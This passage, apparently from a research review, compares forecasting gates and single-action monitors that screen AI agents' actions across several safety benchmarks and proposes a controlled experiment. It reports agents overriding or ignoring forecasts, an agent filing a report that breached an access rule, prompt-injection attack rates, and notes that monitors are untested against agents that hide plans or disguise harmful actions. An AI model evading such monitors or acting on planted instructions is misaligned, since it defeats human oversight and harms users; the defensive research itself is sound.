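| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% | 97.5% → 94.0% |

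In digital work, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents and lowered the completion score of three. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues measured the Qwen agent without forecasts two more times, and it scored 78.8 and 77.4, compared with 76.8 the first time. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that 2-point spread, but the gains for Qwen and GLM are much larger.

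The Qwen agent also became safer when a different model made the forecasts. Its safety score rose by 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash as forecaster and by 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 points when it forecast for itself.

In the home setting, only Gemini clearly benefited from the gate. GLM did worse with it, and Qwen hardly changed. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the share of safe successes fell by 1.5 points over all runs but rose by 2.2 points when Zhao and colleagues excluded runs whose safety the checks could not determine.

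The gate may have had less effect in the household tests because of the type of harm involved. Most risks in IS-Bench arise when the agent leaves out a later precaution, such as turning off the stove. A gate that blocks dangerous actions can't make the agent take a missing precaution.

A forecaster can also identify a danger but rate the risk too low to prevent it. In one recorded run, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. The forecaster again flagged the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

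### Forecasts that agents can ignore

Optional forecasts had little effect on safety in digital work. Compared with no forecasts, the safety score fell by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and rose by 0.6 for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Qwen's drop is probably real, since its score also fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points when the two other models made the forecasts.

On HarnessAudit, agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, depending on the model. But the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was 0% to 20%.

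Some agents treated a forecast as permission. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the forecaster before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The forecaster found no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule. In a run without a forecaster, an agent that had to clean an electric fan decided by itself to switch it off first. Agents that think ahead like this have less to gain from a separate forecast.

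Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* that poor forecasts are only part of the problem. They let nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real, so the forecasts were perfect. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate to a target, move objects with a robot arm and solve box-pushing puzzles.

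Access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the copy in almost every run, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance was lower on every task than with no simulator.

Some agents repeated the same simulation or kept replanning without acting, and others misread the result. Agents also tended to simulate only the plan they already favoured, when comparing several might have revealed a better one. The test's design may explain part of the loss, since each simulation in the published procedure uses one of the agent's limited turns.

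These results measure success at tasks, not safety, and the models are now old. Newer models may benefit from forecasts, since GPT-5, the strongest model tested, raised its success on the frozen lake from 77% to 89%. Still, the study shows that an accurate forecast can be useless to an agent that has to decide when to request it and how to use it. A gate makes part of that decision for the agent, which may be why it improved safety in digital work while optional forecasts mostly did not.

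### Changing the explanation and keeping the verdict

When a gate blocks an action, the agent also receives an explanation. To test whether its content matters, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in five ways. Four kept the verdict of risky or safe but deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or substituted meaningless text of about the same length. Three of these also removed the advice on what to do instead. The fifth reversed the verdict, so the gate tended to block actions that the forecaster considered safe and admit those it considered risky.

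A separate test replaced the forecast with the truth. The proposed action ran in an isolated copy of the environment, and the gate judged what actually happened. These are some of the results for the Qwen agent on HarnessAudit:

| What the gate and the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate and no forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Correct verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
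| Reversed verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

"Correct" in the third row means only that the verdict is the one the forecaster gave. Safety was slightly higher with an unrelated explanation than with the normal one, so blocking the agent was enough to avoid the danger, even if the agent didn't understand it. However, the completion score fell by more than ten points. A useful explanation seems to help the agent find a permitted way to finish the job. An agent that gets less done also has fewer chances to break a rule.

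These four tests are evidence about the explanation. They don't show that forecasting is useless, because the forecaster still produced the verdict in each test by considering the action's consequences. The explanation also mattered more to Gemini than to Qwen or GLM. When Zhao and colleagues deleted, replaced or garbled the text, GLM followed Qwen's pattern, but Gemini became less safe and less successful.

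The reversed verdict produced a higher safety score than the normal forecast because the agent could hardly do anything. Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7. A safety score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much work the agent still does.

Replacing the normal forecast with the real result of an action left safety about the same for Qwen and GLM. For Gemini, safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. Errors in predicting the next state may therefore have held Gemini back, but they don't explain the violations that remained for the other two agents. Running one action in a copy of the environment can't reveal harm that depends on what the agent does later.

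### A second look or a look ahead?

Besides forecasting harm, the gate in these experiments made another call to a language model, which read the proposed action alongside the safety rules, and gave the agent a chance to revise. The extra call, the rules or the chance to revise could each prevent a violation without a forecast. Similarly, a person who rereads an email before sending it may notice the wrong address without thinking about what the stranger would do with the contents.

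Zhao and colleagues did not test a gate that used the same model, rules and revisions but judged only the present action, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from forecasting and how much from checking the action a second time. The closest comparison is the test with real results, in which the gate had no forecast of later steps. It did about as well as the forecasting gate for two agents and better for the third. This suggests that the forecasts of later risk added little, but the comparison isn't fair because the gate with real results had perfect knowledge of the action's immediate effect.

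Better evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who removed the forecast from the Vanguard monitor and kept the rest. On LPS-Bench, which includes many delayed harms, about 43 of 570 tasks ended unsafely with the full monitor. That number rose to 93 without the written forecast, and to 120 in a version that had never learned to forecast. It was 30 when the real continuation replaced the forecast.

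Those differences are far larger than SafePred's difference of three tasks. Results from two other systems also suggest that lookahead helps. When Wang and colleagues left out the stage in which SafeMCP learned how environments respond, its agents' score for carrying out harmful requests on AgentHarm rose from 0.19 to 0.26, and their score on harmless requests fell slightly. Lin and colleagues found that having DreamGuard score the predicted state instead of the present one mainly reduced false alarms.

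Yet none of these comparisons held the false alarm rate constant, and a monitor can prevent more harm simply by blocking more actions. Xiong and colleagues trained one version of Vanguard with more weight on useful forecasts and less on accurate ones. It cut attacks and unsafe runs to an average of 3.4%, compared with 7.2% for the standard version, but the agent completed only 46.4% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, down from 68.0%.

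The opposite happened when the forecaster and the judge were trained separately and forecasts weren't rewarded for leading to the right verdict. On LPS-Bench, 48.4% of tasks then ended unsafely, more than twice the share for the version that had never learned to forecast. A forecast can evidently make a judge worse if it leaves out what the judge needs. But this version also let the agent complete more harmless tasks than the one without forecasting, so greater leniency may explain part of the difference.

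Strictness can't explain the full Vanguard's advantage on AgentDojo, because forecasting also increased the amount of harmless work completed there. It might explain the advantage on LPS-Bench, for which there is no measure of harmless work.

### Monitors that do well without forecasting

Chen and colleagues compared lookahead with single-action monitors from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to beat. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor with 4 billion parameters that judges individual actions. The monitor averaged 84.8% accuracy on tests of single steps and had the highest average F1 score, 84.1%, of the agent monitors in that paper's comparison. Those tests used labelled recordings, so they don't show how much harm the monitor would prevent.

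*PROACT-Agent* reports such a test of its history-aware monitor. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find the first point at which an agent should stop, using recorded runs cut into successively longer pieces, with labels from other language models.

On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 2,173 of 10,439 cases (20.8%) without the monitor and in 42 (0.4%) with it. The monitor also wrongly stopped 7 of 97 harmless runs. The attack figures leave out attacks that aim only to stop the agent from working, because a monitor that ends the run would help those attacks succeed.

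Vanguard, which does forecast, reduced successful attacks on the same benchmark from 16.6% to 5.4%. Both teams protected a version of Qwen3-32B but used different collections of attacks, so comparing the figures can't establish which monitor is better. Even so, the results show that a monitor can stop nearly all of a large set of planted instructions without forecasting.

The timing of the monitor's checks suits this kind of danger, because it reads a malicious instruction on a web page before the agent decides what to do next. But it doesn't see a proposed action before that action runs. To prevent the Python upgrade, it would have to stop the agent right after the version error, when nothing harmful has happened and the agent hasn't yet suggested an upgrade. *PROACT-Agent* acknowledges that the monitor can't undo a tool call that has already run.

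The case for lookahead is strongest when the proposed action looks harmless and no earlier observation reveals the danger. Developers have rarely tested it in such cases against a good monitor of another type. They also assume the agent isn't trying to deceive its monitor, so their results don't show how well lookahead works against one that hides its plans or chooses actions to look harmless. An adversary can also distort the forecast by attacking the world model.

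### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would keep the judge and the gate the same and change only whether the judge receives a forecast. Each task would need to involve delayed harm and have a harmless version for comparison. In one task, for example, an agent replaces the Python version on a computer whose package manager depends on it. In the harmless version, the agent runs the same command in a disposable environment where nothing else uses Python. A monitor that flags every upgrade would then gain nothing, because each harm it prevented would come with a false alarm.

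At least five versions of the monitor would be useful:

| What the judge receives | What the version tests |
|---|---|
| The instruction, history, proposed action and safety rules | How much a second look achieves |
| The same, plus a forecast | Whether forecasting improves on that |
| The same as the first, plus time to write an equally long analysis of the present action | Whether extra computation explains the improvement |
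| The same as the first, plus a forecast from another task | Whether any added text has the same effect |
| The same as the first, plus what really happened next | How much a perfect forecast could achieve |

The third version matters because a capable judge may think ahead without being told to. The judge's written analysis would show how often it did. If this version prevented as much delayed harm as the one with a forecast, an operator could use a careful single-action monitor instead of running a separate forecaster.

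All five versions would need the same false alarm rate. Each judge would give a graded score, and the researchers would use a separate set of safe runs to choose thresholds at which every version interrupts, for instance, 5% of those runs. SafePred's all-or-nothing scores would have to be made graded. The agent should also get the same advice and the same number of revisions after every warning, so that the effect of better advice isn't mistaken for better foresight.

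The researchers should then let each task run to its end and inspect the result, for example by checking whether the package manager still works. This avoids relying on another language model to classify actions as risky. They should report the harm prevented and the harmless work completed separately for immediate and delayed dangers. If forecasting works as its supporters expect, its advantage should be largest for delayed dangers.

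The unguarded agent must also cause harm often enough to leave room for improvement, which it did not in SafePred's 44 tasks. An 80% chance of detecting an increase in prevented harm from 85% to 95% would require about 140 harmful tasks per version, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. LPS-Bench is already large enough, and Xiong and colleagues have built three of the five versions. The main additions still needed are the harmless twins, the common false alarm rate and a judge with the same thinking time but no forecast.
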